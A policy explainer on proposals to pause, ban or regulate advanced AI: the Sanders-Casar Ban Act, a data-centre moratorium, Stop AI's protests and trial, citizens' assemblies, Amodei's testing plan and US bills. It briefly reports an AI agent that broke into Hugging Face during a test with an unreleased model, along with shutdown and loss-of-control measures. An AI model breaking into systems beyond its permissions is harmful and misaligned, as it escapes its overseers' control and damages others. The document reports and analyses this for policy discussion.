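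Once the pause ended, a company that wanted to build an advanced system would have to go through roughly these steps:

1. The company obtains a charter from the Department of Artificial Intelligence, a new cabinet-level body. Anyone who builds or sells advanced AI would need one.
2. It submits its plans to the department before development begins.
3. The department monitors the system at every stage for dangerous capabilities and supervises their removal. A board of experts provides scientific and technical advice.
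4. The company gets final approval before it releases the system to the public.

The monitoring in the third step would have to cover unreleased models, so officials would need access to the companies' own computers. Otherwise a company could finish a strong model, never apply to release it, and use it internally to design the next one, which is what Casar wants to prevent.

A person who violated or tried to evade the pause or the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company would face the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business.

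The companies' own promises to pause lack any such penalty. In the earlier two-company example, a company gained 1 point by breaking its word and racing while its rival paused. If it would lose 10 points by being dissolved, cheating leaves it worse off on average whenever the chance of getting caught is above 10%. But judges might hesitate to dissolve a company the size of Google over one training run, and a punishment nobody expects deters less than a smaller, more likely one. The threat of prison may worry executives more than the threat of dissolution.

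### Before the department opens

The pause would start at once and end when the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. The sponsors' one-page summary and press releases do not name anyone to enforce it in the meantime. Violations would be crimes, so federal prosecutors could presumably bring charges, but without inspectors they would depend on whistleblowers and on what the companies chose to reveal. The prosecutors also work for President Donald Trump, who opposes any pause.

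The gap could last a long time. The Department of Homeland Security opened in early 2003, a few months after Congress created it, but it mostly took over existing agencies and their staff. The AI department would have to hire experts away from companies that pay them very well. It would then have to write its rules. Federal agencies usually need more than a year to issue a major rule because they must publish a draft, invite comments and respond to them.

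If nobody ever staffed the department, the pause would continue until Congress changed the law. The "fully staffed" condition is hard to meet because large agencies nearly always have vacancies, and federal bodies can go without key members for years. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from federal employees, could not decide cases for five years after January 2017 because it had too few members.

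This would give the president considerable control over the length of the pause. A president who supported the pause could prolong it by leaving senior posts empty, while one who opposed it could quickly fill them with people who would write lenient rules, and the companies would willingly suggest candidates. Congress could also prolong the pause without voting to do so, by refusing to fund the department. The drafters could address some of these problems by naming an existing agency to enforce the pause from the first day and by setting a date on which Congress must vote to continue it.

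### Stopping construction instead

Sanders had already tried to slow AI development by another route. On 25 March 2026, he and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic congresswoman from New York, announced a bill to impose a moratorium on building new AI data centres. His office called this a "reasonable pause to the development of AI" that would give democracy a chance to catch up (*Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026). Sanders introduced the bill the same day, and it went to the Senate commerce committee (*To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers*, U.S. Senate, 2026).

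The draft text, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), covers two kinds of site. The first is any site that develops or runs AI models "at scale", which the draft does not define. The second is any site with a peak load above 20 megawatts that either can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or has cooling systems that bring liquid to individual components. Connected sites with the same owner count as one, so a company could not avoid the moratorium by splitting a large data centre into small buildings.

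The 20-megawatt figure roughly matches the threshold in the September bill. If an H100 uses about 1.6 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, a 20-megawatt site can power 12,500 of them. At 10¹⁵ useful operations a second each, these chips would perform 10²⁵ operations in just over nine days.

Construction and upgrading could not begin or continue until Congress passed one or more laws to ensure that:

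- the federal government reviews and approves AI products before their release;
- workers share in the economic gains, with policies to prevent AI from displacing them;
- new data centres do not raise consumers' bills, worsen climate change, harm the environment or receive government subsidies;
- new data centres create union jobs, and the communities they affect can approve or reject them.

One of these laws would also have to state expressly that the moratorium was over, so a company could not go to court and argue that the conditions had already been met. The conditions do not bind Congress, which can repeal any law it has made. A future majority that wanted more data centres could end the moratorium with a one-sentence law that did nothing to protect jobs.

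The bill would halt construction already under way, and might also stop companies from replacing old chips with faster ones, depending on how officials interpreted "upgrading". But training could continue in existing data centres, and a company could move chips from serving customers to training a stronger model. The moratorium would gradually limit how large training runs could become, but it might have little effect on frontier development in its first months.

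The Secretary of Energy would enforce the bill from the start, and could issue subpoenas, demand written answers, carry out inspections and make future permits depend on compliance. The Secretary would also publish a quarterly report on each data centre's energy, water, noise, wages and much else. The bill contains no fines or prison terms. Construction is hard to hide, since anyone with a view of the site could tell whether work had stopped, whereas the September bill depends on detecting what a company's computers are doing.

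Sanders's office reported that by the time he announced the bill, more than 100 local communities had enacted their own moratoriums and 12 states were considering them. New York paused very large data centres in 2026. A state pause has the same weakness as a national one on a smaller scale, because a company can build across the border and still serve the same customers. It can protect local residents from higher bills or noise, but it does little to slow AI development.

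### What the October marchers asked for

The campaigners behind the Freeze AI walkout of 20 October wanted development to stop until the public had a say, a share of the economic gains and proper safeguards. Neither of Sanders's bills provides all three.

| Demand | Data centre bill (March) | Ban Act (September) |
|---|---|---|
| A halt | No building or upgrading of AI data centres | No development of systems at or above 10²⁵ operations |
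| A public say | Communities can accept or reject new data centres near them | Officials decide, with advice from experts |
| An economic share | Laws must spread the wealth and prevent job losses | None in the sponsors' summary |
| Safeguards | Federal approval before release | Charters, advance plans, monitoring and approval before release |

The March bill is closer to the marchers' conditions than the September bill, which is closer to what most people would call a freeze on AI. The Ban Act would give people who walked out over jobs little apart from a delay. Sanders addressed the economic side in another bill in June, which would create a sovereign wealth fund (a public investment fund) from a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies. Congress would need to pass all three bills to meet every demand on the marchers' list.

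The demand for a public say is the hardest to turn into law. Under the March bill, residents could reject a building but could not vote on the models inside it. Under the September bill, the public would elect the politicians who appoint the officials, as it does for any other regulator. Irreplaceable wrote on its walkout page that it is time for "the people to determine the future of AI", and a department of government experts is a modest version of that. It would still take the decision away from chief executives, whose control over it was the campaign's main complaint. The experts would also probably be better than voters in a referendum at judging whether a model can help someone make a virus.

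### A law that binds one country

Casar acknowledged on 23 September that some people, including people in the tech industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. According to Landes, critics worry about China and also argue that a pause by one country might not reduce the danger.

The bill would make it American policy to seek a worldwide ban on superintelligence through agreements, coordination with allies and export controls. The new department would work on this with the State Department. Casar also argued that letting companies set rules according to their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". That is a good argument for compulsory rules, but it doesn't answer the objection about China.

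Sanders told the Associated Press that Ronald Reagan, an "arch-conservative", had been smart enough to sit down with Mikhail Gorbachev and work out a nuclear treaty, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, carried by the Los Angeles Times. Casar made the same Cold War comparison in an interview excerpted in Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*.

The history supports negotiating with an enemy more than it supports stopping first. Reagan's government put new missiles into Europe in 1983 and kept them there until the treaty of 1987 required both sides to remove such weapons. Gorbachev tried stopping first, halting Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985 and inviting the United States to join him. The Americans kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987.

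The sponsors could reply that the United States is in a better position than Gorbachev was, because it is ahead. MIRI estimates the lead at about six months. In a halt of that length, the United States would lose little besides the lead, and its offer to China would become more believable. But the bill continues the pause until a department is ready, which would probably take longer. If China had not agreed to anything after six months, Congress would have to choose between ending the pause before the rules were written and letting a Chinese company move ahead.

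The March bill takes a tougher approach, requiring the Secretary of Commerce to ban exports of chips, computers, networking equipment and data storage for AI to any country without laws comparable to those that would end the American moratorium. Sanders's office said that this would "stop a global race". Cutting off American chips would slow other countries down. But hardly any country combines government approval of AI products with guaranteed union jobs in data centres and a local veto over building them, so the ban would apply to Britain and Japan as well as China. The United States itself would not have such laws when the bill passed. China also makes its own AI chips, and allies who could no longer buy American ones might buy China's instead.

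Both bills also rely on a selective reading of what the companies' leaders have offered. In the March bill's opening findings, Sanders cites Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei as supporters of a pause or slowdown. He accurately notes that both men wanted others to stop or slow down too, but the bill's moratorium contains no such condition, and neither man has endorsed it.

### The chances in Congress

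When Sanders and Casar unveiled the Ban Act, the Associated Press considered it unlikely to pass a Congress that Republicans controlled. The sponsors wanted Democrats to make it a top priority if they won the November midterms. Landes reports that Democrats won both chambers, and that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman from Arizona, responded by calling for a pause, a regulator and a permanent ban. The Senate and House versions of the bill, S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, were still in committee.

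They and the data centre bill will expire with the present Congress on 3 January 2027. The sponsors can reintroduce them to a friendlier House and Senate, but most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to get past a filibuster, and some Democrats may balk at 20-year prison sentences. Several members of Congress have proposed to regulate frontier AI without pausing it first, which gives cautious colleagues an easier bill to support.

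Current employees of AI companies have endorsed the Ban Act. One of them, Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, thinks the "most likely outcome" of the present course is an existential catastrophe. Their endorsements show that the bill has support beyond people who dislike technology, though a few signatures are weak evidence of what most of their colleagues think.

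Some groups that might have been allies have been less supportive of the sponsors. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, told Roll Call that the sponsors deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously, but he preferred "a more measured approach". Opponents object to the pause itself. In *Sanders Casar AI ban would sacrifice American innovation competitiveness* (2026), Daniel Castro, president of the technology think tank ITIF, called a ban on advances in AI "a profound mistake" that would give up lower costs for families and medical progress.

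The biggest obstacle is President Trump. The day before Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, he told the UN General Assembly that "we will only encourage superintelligence". Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, so unless Trump changes his mind or many Republicans vote against him, neither bill is likely to become law before he leaves office in January 2029.

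## A permanent ban, or a decision left to the public

The Sanders and Casar bill would permanently ban superintelligence but let companies resume work on other advanced models once officials had written rules for them. Stop AI thinks no rules could make those models safe and wants to ban them too. Pull the Plug objects to experts and officials making the decision.

### Stop AI's case for a permanent ban

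Stop AI wants governments to permanently ban artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that is more intelligent and economically productive than any one person in every domain. In its proposal to governments, the group argues that no experiment could show that such a system will stay safe forever and never have a goal that leads to human extinction, so nobody should build one, even to cure cancer. If this is right, safety research during a pause could never show that AGI is safe to build. The group also expects AGI to take most jobs and fears that it could permanently destroy democracy, both of which could happen even if the system always obeyed its owners.

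The argument about evidence sets an impossible standard. No experiment can show that a nuclear reactor will stay safe forever, but regulators license reactors once the risk is low enough. Stop AI could reply that people recover from a reactor accident and might not recover from a hostile superintelligence. That is a good reason to demand far stronger evidence than for a reactor, but demanding certainty means rejecting the technology whatever the evidence shows.

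The group would build this decision into the regulator, a federal agency whose members would have to be experts in AI, not profit from it, and believe that nobody can ever control an AGI. A researcher who found a way to control one would then have to convince officials chosen partly because they believed it was impossible.

Stop AI's technical limits are also much stricter than those in the pause proposals. Under its plan, governments would destroy every general-purpose model at least as capable as GPT-4, starting with any that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. They would then lower the limit for all neural networks to 10¹² FLOP. One H100 chip does that much useful computation in a thousandth of a second. By the usual formula for training compute, a model with a million parameters could be trained on only about 170,000 tokens, the length of a long novel. The group wants to leave room for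 specialised tools, but this limit would ban nearly all of them.

The number is probably a mistake. Stop AI compares it to the 80 teraFLOPS of IBM's Watson, the computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Watson's figure is a speed, in operations per second, whereas a limit on training applies to the total number of operations.

### The blockades and the trial

On 21 October 2024, Stop AI planned a sit-in at the entrance gate of OpenAI's office. The group claimed in its press release that a small group could "very easily" stop AGI by repeatedly barricading company offices and data centres. But one of the organisers hoped to annoy OpenAI and attract attention, and thought that stopping AI development would take many communities acting together, according to *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*, a post published with the release.

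The blockade that led to a trial took place on 22 February 2025, when members chained and padlocked OpenAI's front door and sat down in front of it, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors*. The police told them that they were on private property and could continue on the public pavement a few feet away, but they refused to move. Prosecutors charged Guido Reichstadter, Sam Kirchner and Wynd Kaufmyn. All three were still awaiting trial when KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial* appeared.

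Kaufmyn, a 68-year-old retired teacher, was the first Stop AI member to stand trial in San Francisco. She planned to use the necessity defence, which excuses a crime committed to prevent a more serious harm. California courts also require that the harm was imminent and that the defendant had no adequate legal alternative. Her defence team subpoenaed Sam Altman to testify about the danger, serving him while he was on stage at a public event. The court quashed the subpoena in December 2025, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*.

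Stuart Russell, the computer scientist who had signed the 2023 letter, testified for Kaufmyn. The jury still found her guilty of all four misdemeanours, including trespassing and unlawful assembly. Her lawyer said the judge then dismissed the charge of interfering with a business because of free speech concerns. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reported that in June 2026 she received 14 days in jail, of which she would serve seven, and an order to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. She went to jail on 14 August.

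David Krueger, an AI safety researcher at the University of Montreal, told reporters that Kaufmyn could become "the Rosa Parks of AI risk", according to NDTV's *First AI Protester Sent To Jail Tells OpenAI, Anthropic And Meta*. The verdict is weak evidence of how dangerous AI is, because a juror could have believed all of Russell's testimony and still thought that Kaufmyn had legal ways to act on it.

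She and her colleagues have since turned to City Hall, because they think it is up to legislators to stop the companies. About 20 people came to Stop AI's press conference after the sentencing. The group's long-term plan is to bring 3.5% of Americans, or about 12 million people, into peaceful protest, and then to help people in China and Russia do the same.

### The split of November 2025

Stop AI expelled Kirchner, one of its two founders, in November 2025. According to its public statement, he had assaulted a member who refused to give him access to the group's funds. He had also renounced nonviolence, and the victim feared he might get a weapon and use it against AI company employees. The group said it had warned the police and the companies' security staff, although it knew of no specific threat. It also asked Kirchner to let his friends know he was all right.

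OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices on 21 November and told staff to take off their badges when they left. WIRED received no immediate reply from Kirchner for *OpenAI Locks Down San Francisco Offices*, so these accounts come from his former colleagues and from callers to the police. No attack followed. Kirchner disappeared that week, and in 2026 Kaufmyn asked him on a livestream to get in touch.

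The group seems to have broken less completely with Reichstadter, its other founder. He spoke at its press conference before Kaufmyn's trial, and Gazetteer SF described him as currently affiliated with the group.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher and critic of both Stop AI and PauseAI, told Goldman that talk of imminent extinction can radicalise young, anxious followers even if nobody calls for violence. Stop AI runs this risk because it urges people, in its proposal, to do "everything possible, short of violence" to survive. It justifies ruling out violence partly by citing a study that found peaceful protest about twice as effective, but that reason would not restrain a member who had decided that peaceful protest was failing. But Valerie Sizemore, one of the group's five leaders, told Goldman that the attack on Altman's home makes nonviolent organising more important, because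 such organising gives people "something other than violence to do".

### A ban with two conditions

Far more people have signed a milder call for prohibition, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published on 22 October 2025. Reuters' *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban* (2025) reported that the signatories ranged from the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck. The signatories want to ban the development of superintelligence at least until most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". The count on the statement's page later reached 71,390, including 5,000 signatures from another campaign group's petition.

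The ban would let companies train stronger models, as long as these fell short of superintelligence. The institute defines superintelligence inconsistently. On the statement's page, it can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". In the press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, it only has to outperform them on most of these tasks, which a model could do several years sooner.

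Russell, who signed, said in the release that the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. New drugs face a similar rule, which supports his view, but a drug company knows which regulator to convince. The signatories did not say who would judge whether scientists agreed or whether the public had been persuaded. Many of the scientists who know most about frontier models work for the companies that want to build superintelligence, so a finding of agreement could depend on whether their views are counted. "Strong" support could mean 51% or 70%, in the United States or worldwide, in an opinion poll or a referendum.

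Opinion polls would be easy to misuse. The institute's American poll found that 64% wanted no superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable, and that 5% supported the current unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll does not support that conclusion, because some of the other 95% may have been undecided or have wanted light regulation.

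The two conditions are also only a minimum, so no one would have to lift the ban even if both were met. If scientists never reached a consensus, the ban would be permanent, which is what Stop AI expects and wants.

Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, called the statement counterproductive and silly. According to the Marketing AI Institute's summary, his main objection is that nobody can prove superintelligence safe without first building it. Governments would then need an official institution to build it, and Ball fears that a global institution of this kind would have almost unchecked power. He said he would have kept quiet about a plain call never to build superintelligence. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who had assumed the authors added the conditions to win over people like Ball.

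Zvi Mowshowitz collected the replies in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. The blogger Scott Alexander argued that people can agree on a goal and work out the details later. Tegmark pointed out that campaigners demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". That is a fair defence of a short statement, but the history also shows why the details matter. Britain's early laws against child labour in the mills had little effect until 1833, when Parliament appointed inspectors to enforce them.

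Mowshowitz, who signed, does not think anyone can prove superintelligence safe and would accept a very low risk. He also argued that the ban would barely affect companies for the next few years, because its loudest critics did not expect superintelligence by then. This argument is less reassuring now than it was in 2025, because forecasters now expect superhuman AI researchers in 2027.

### Binding citizens' assemblies

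Pull the Plug is more specific about how to find out what the public wants. It asks the British government to fund citizens' assemblies on AI and to carry out their decisions. On its website, the group describes the assemblies as juries of ordinary people advised by experts, and threatens to set up its own if the government listens to lobbyists instead.

An independent assembly would need to be open about its funding, because critics of its verdict would ask who had paid for it. The group has about 300 members and an anonymous funder who works in the AI industry, organisers said in *Pull the plug*, an article carried by Formosa Deportiva.

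Organisers choose the members of a citizens' assembly by lot, in two stages. They first write to a large random sample of households. They then draw members from the people who volunteer, so that the group matches the population in age, sex, region and other characteristics. For Climate Assembly UK, which met in 2020, the organisers wrote to 30,000 households and picked about 110 members. Fewer than one household in ten volunteered, so even a demographically balanced assembly consists of people who were willing to give up their weekends.

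The members usually meet over several weekends, according to the Institute for Government's *Citizens' assemblies*. They hear from experts and campaigners, discuss the evidence in small groups and vote on recommendations. In Ireland the recommendations go to a parliamentary committee. The government must set a timetable for its response but does not have to accept them.

Pull the Plug wants more than that, but a British assembly could not bind Parliament for good, because Parliament can repeal any law. A government could promise to introduce whatever bill the assembly asked for, but MPs could still vote it down. Parliament could also commit itself in advance, as it did before the 2011 referendum on the voting system. The law that called the referendum contained the new voting rules and required a minister to bring them into force if most voters said yes, so MPs knew what they might be agreeing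 to. An assembly on AI would write its own proposals, so to commit in advance, MPs would have to give ministers broad powers to turn unknown recommendations into law.

Other supporters of assemblies ask for less. A report described in the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* calls for a permanent British assembly on AI that would make recommendations. There is little sign so far of public pressure for the government to enact what an assembly recommends. The UK Parliament petition *Hold an urgent Citizens’ Assembly on AI and enact its recommendations* closed with 85 signatures, short of the 10,000 needed for a government response.

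### What became of earlier recommendations

Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens and a judge considered abortion over five weekends, ending in April 2017. Most members wanted to allow abortion for any reason, which was more liberal than politicians had expected. A parliamentary committee took up most of their proposals. In May 2018, 66% of voters agreed to remove the constitutional ban, and by the end of the year parliament had legalised abortion on request up to 12 weeks.

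France's climate convention received a stronger promise but had less success. President Emmanuel Macron told its 150 members that he would pass on their proposals "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulations. They produced 149 in June 2020. He rejected three at once, including a tax on dividends, and the government and parliament weakened many others. The members wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train could make the journey in under four hours, but the 2021 law set the limit at two and a half. A proposed climate amendment to the constitution failed because the two chambers could not agree on its wording. The members graded the government's response 3.3 out of 10.

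The Irish assembly had an easier task because it dealt with one question, which voters could settle in a referendum. Most of the French proposals threatened some industry or ministry, which could fight each one separately. An assembly that only had to decide whether to allow superintelligence would resemble the Irish one. Pull the Plug wants people to decide how AI affects jobs, schools, the police and much else, which would probably produce a long list of proposals, as in France.

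Observers disagree about how much citizens' assemblies have achieved on other issues. Transformer notes that campaigners on climate and the economy have often demanded them but have rarely made much headway. Tech Policy Press' *Could a Global Citizens Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race* counts more than 200 climate assemblies and credits them with more ambitious policies.

### Can an assembly decide about AI?

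AI is harder to understand than most subjects that assemblies have considered, and many people hold mistaken beliefs even about vaccines and nuclear power, which scientists have studied for far longer. Supporters reply that assembly members, unlike voters in a referendum, have weeks to learn and can question experts. Members of the French assembly wrote detailed proposals on farming and building insulation.

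With AI, however, experts disagree about the basic facts. An assembly that heard mostly from people as worried as Evan Hubinger might reach a different verdict from one that heard mostly from sceptics. Its members could not settle that dispute, but they could decide how large a risk is acceptable and who should bear it, since experts have no special authority on those questions. Campaigners cannot count on getting the verdict they want. Kaufmyn's jury, like an assembly, consisted of ordinary people, and they had listened to Russell, yet she said their verdict made her "disappointed in humans".

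Time is a bigger problem. The Irish process took about two years from the assembly's first meeting on abortion to the new law. At the same speed, a British assembly that began in January 2027 would lead to a law in early 2029. Pull the Plug and its allies marched in February 2026 for a global pause on frontier research as well as binding assemblies, according to MLex's *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026). A pause would give an assembly time to meet, but someone else would have to impose it.

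The political theorist Hélène Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, proposes to start with something faster:

1. AI companies use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from AI and what it should never do. This produces a draft set of principles within months.
2. People from many countries discuss the draft with one another online, with AI systems as facilitators, and correct it.
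3. Local and national assemblies examine the main questions in depth, and a global assembly approves, changes or replaces the earlier results.

The first step is technically possible, since in 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 users in 159 countries within a week. But the companies would be collecting and summarising public opinion about themselves, which is hard to reconcile with Pull the Plug's aim of taking control away from them. Landemore admits that chatbot users do not represent humanity and that AI models tend to flatten moral differences between cultures. Her process would be faster than Pull the Plug's binding assemblies partly because its final document would have only moral force, like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

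A British assembly could not stop a training run in California or China. This matters less to Pull the Plug than to PauseAI, since Parliament can control how British schools, courts and employers use AI wherever the models come from. Some advocates want a worldwide assembly to decide about superintelligence. One of the five designs in Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) combines a core group drawn by lot from many countries with local assemblies that communities organise themselves. If a core group of 150 were drawn in proportion to each country's population, it would include about 26 people from China and six from the United States. The American government would have to accept the assembly's decision about an industry that the United States leads.

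## The case against a pause

Opponents of a pause disagree about what to do instead. Dario Amodei and most members of Congress who have written AI safety bills want strict rules while companies keep developing stronger models. President Trump and his advisers reject both a pause and new international rules.

### Testing instead of stopping

Amodei's June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposed regulating AI companies much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft makers. Until then Anthropic had mainly supported transparency laws, which make companies publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Amodei thought stricter rules would have been premature in 2023 and 2024 because nobody knew what form the dangers would take, so legislators might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. He says the evidence changed when Anthropic's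 Mythos Preview model showed that AI hacking could disrupt banks and critical infrastructure.

Under his proposal, a new model would go through these steps:

1. If the training run exceeds a set amount of computation, a qualified third party must test the model. The tester can be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects.
2. The tester looks for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three.
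3. If the model presents an unacceptable risk, the government can block its release or reverse it. Officials may not use this power for any other purpose, and the law must protect companies from political favouritism.

This has advantages over a pause. Testers would judge what a model can do, whereas a compute limit stops harmless and dangerous models alike. Safe models would still reach customers, and Congress could act without waiting for Beijing. Amodei accepts that the comparison with aircraft may not last. If AI comes to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials", he writes, governments may need more aggressive measures. Many campaigners think it already does, so they disagree with him partly about timing.

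Opponents also object that an AI model, unlike an aircraft that has not yet flown, can do harm before its release. The agent that broke into Hugging Face used a model that OpenAI had not released, so a check at release would have come too late.

The tests are another weak point. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, found that the most important requirements in OpenAI's similar blueprint for a federal law, including evaluations of severe risks and outside audits, rely on methods that do not yet exist. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project fear that companies would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

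If the tests are inconclusive, Amodei's June proposal would let a company release its model, whereas most versions of a pause would not let it train the model at all. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty is ambiguous on this point.

Amodei went further in his essay of 30 November. He called for mandatory risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, which would address the problem of unreleased models. He would also block the training of models whose safeguards are inadequate for their abilities, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. His law would amount to a pause for those models.

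He also wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before they use a powerful new model to develop its successor. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic already waits 14 days, with an exception for safety work. Even if training took no time, a 60-day wait would limit companies to about six generations of models a year, and a 90-day wait to about four. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety non-profit, called this "too fast" and said that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. These figures support his concern, since four generations in a year, each better at research than the last, could still produce large advances.

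Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal think tank, liked the essay but doubted that Anthropic would lobby for it. He said the company had backed only one federal bill, its own draft of October 2026. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the draft would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to halt a model only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Bullock had called the draft "pretty reasonable" in October, so his later anger is partly about how far the draft falls short of the essay. Anthropic could answer him by endorsing one of the stronger bills now in Congress.

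### The bills and the state laws

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. A fourth bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security shut systems down (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026).

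The states have moved faster. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, and three states have since passed laws for frontier developers. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, both from 2026, describe the main duties these laws impose.

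| Bill or law | What it requires | Who enforces it | What officials can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (House bill; revised version announced in November) | Published safety plans, incident reports and outside audits, but no binding federal safety standards | Commerce Department, with licensed auditors | Development as well as release; in the July text, development only if catastrophe is imminent |
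| MONITOR Act (Senate bill) | Approval before release, with checks by independent organisations | Commerce Department | Release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government safety standards, evaluators inside companies, and tests before internal use or release | Commerce Department | Release, and potentially development |
| AI Kill Switch Act (House bill) | A working means of shutdown; incident reports within 15 days | Department of Homeland Security | Systems that companies offer to others, but not training |
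| California's SB 53 (in force) | Published safety plans, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protection | State attorney general | Neither |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Published safety plans; incident reports within 72 hours | State authorities, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation | Neither |
| Illinois' SB 315 (from the start of 2027) | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 | State authorities | Neither |

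The Kill Switch bill might not have covered the incident that prompted it. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, which began in a test with an unreleased model. The bill applies only to systems that a company offers to others, and it excludes incidents that occur during structured testing.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend development in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines such a risk with the same figures as Anthropic's draft (more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage) and requires a single incident to cause the harm. Nobody has reported losses on that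 scale from the break-in. To order a halt in July, officials would have had to argue that something far worse was about to happen, an argument that is hard to make until a disaster has occurred.

Under the SAFE AI Act, a Commerce Department body called CAISI could set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development, such as computation. Hashim and colleagues note that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. In principle it could also set the permitted growth to zero, which would be a pause. Campaigners have reason to like this bill, but most of its measures would start only after 18 months. If Congress passed it in spring 2027, they would take effect in autumn 2028, too late for the AI Futures Project's 2027 date. Only the emergency power to halt a model would take effect almost immediately.

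The better argument for these bills is that Congress might pass one. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats in January (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), so a bill that all of them supported would still need four Republicans to overcome a filibuster. One of the SAFE AI Act's three sponsors, Celeste Maloy of Utah, is a Republican. She wants companies to show that they have "done their homework" before a powerful system goes into wide use (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Conservatives can accept that requirement more easily than a nationwide halt, though Trump would have to sign either one.

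California may get the power to shut down an AI system before the federal government does. On 23 November, Governor Gavin Newsom asked state lawmakers to let the state shut down a system that is about to cause harm if the company behind it is unable or unwilling to control it, as Saxena reported in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*.

People can want regulation without opposing a pause. On 16 September the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter, joined Consumer Reports and others in a letter to the Senate from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group. The groups asked for binding government standards and compulsory independent audits. They called this a minimum and did not mention a pause.

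### The White House's objections

Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that AI would be bigger than the Industrial Revolution and that he was "not going to stifle growth". He said the United States was ahead of China "by a lot" and would stay ahead. Arab News reported that he dismissed international oversight as a "globalist scheme".

His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had said much the same in 2025, when he told the Security Council that the United States totally rejected centralised international control of AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an administration that wants to win the race against China and remove regulation it considers burdensome.

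One serious argument against a pause is that the country that leads in AI may gain a lasting military and economic advantage, and that voters can remove a president who misuses that advantage but can't remove an international official. Trump can also object to specific terms in the treaty proposals. Under MIRI's draft, an American company would need a Chinese inspector's written approval for a medium-sized training run.

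MIRI's researchers can answer that American inspectors would have the same power over Chinese companies, and that the United States could veto nearly every decision. Campaigners think the lead is worth little if the leader cannot control what it builds. That reply depends on their estimate of the danger, and it also assumes that China would keep to a pause.

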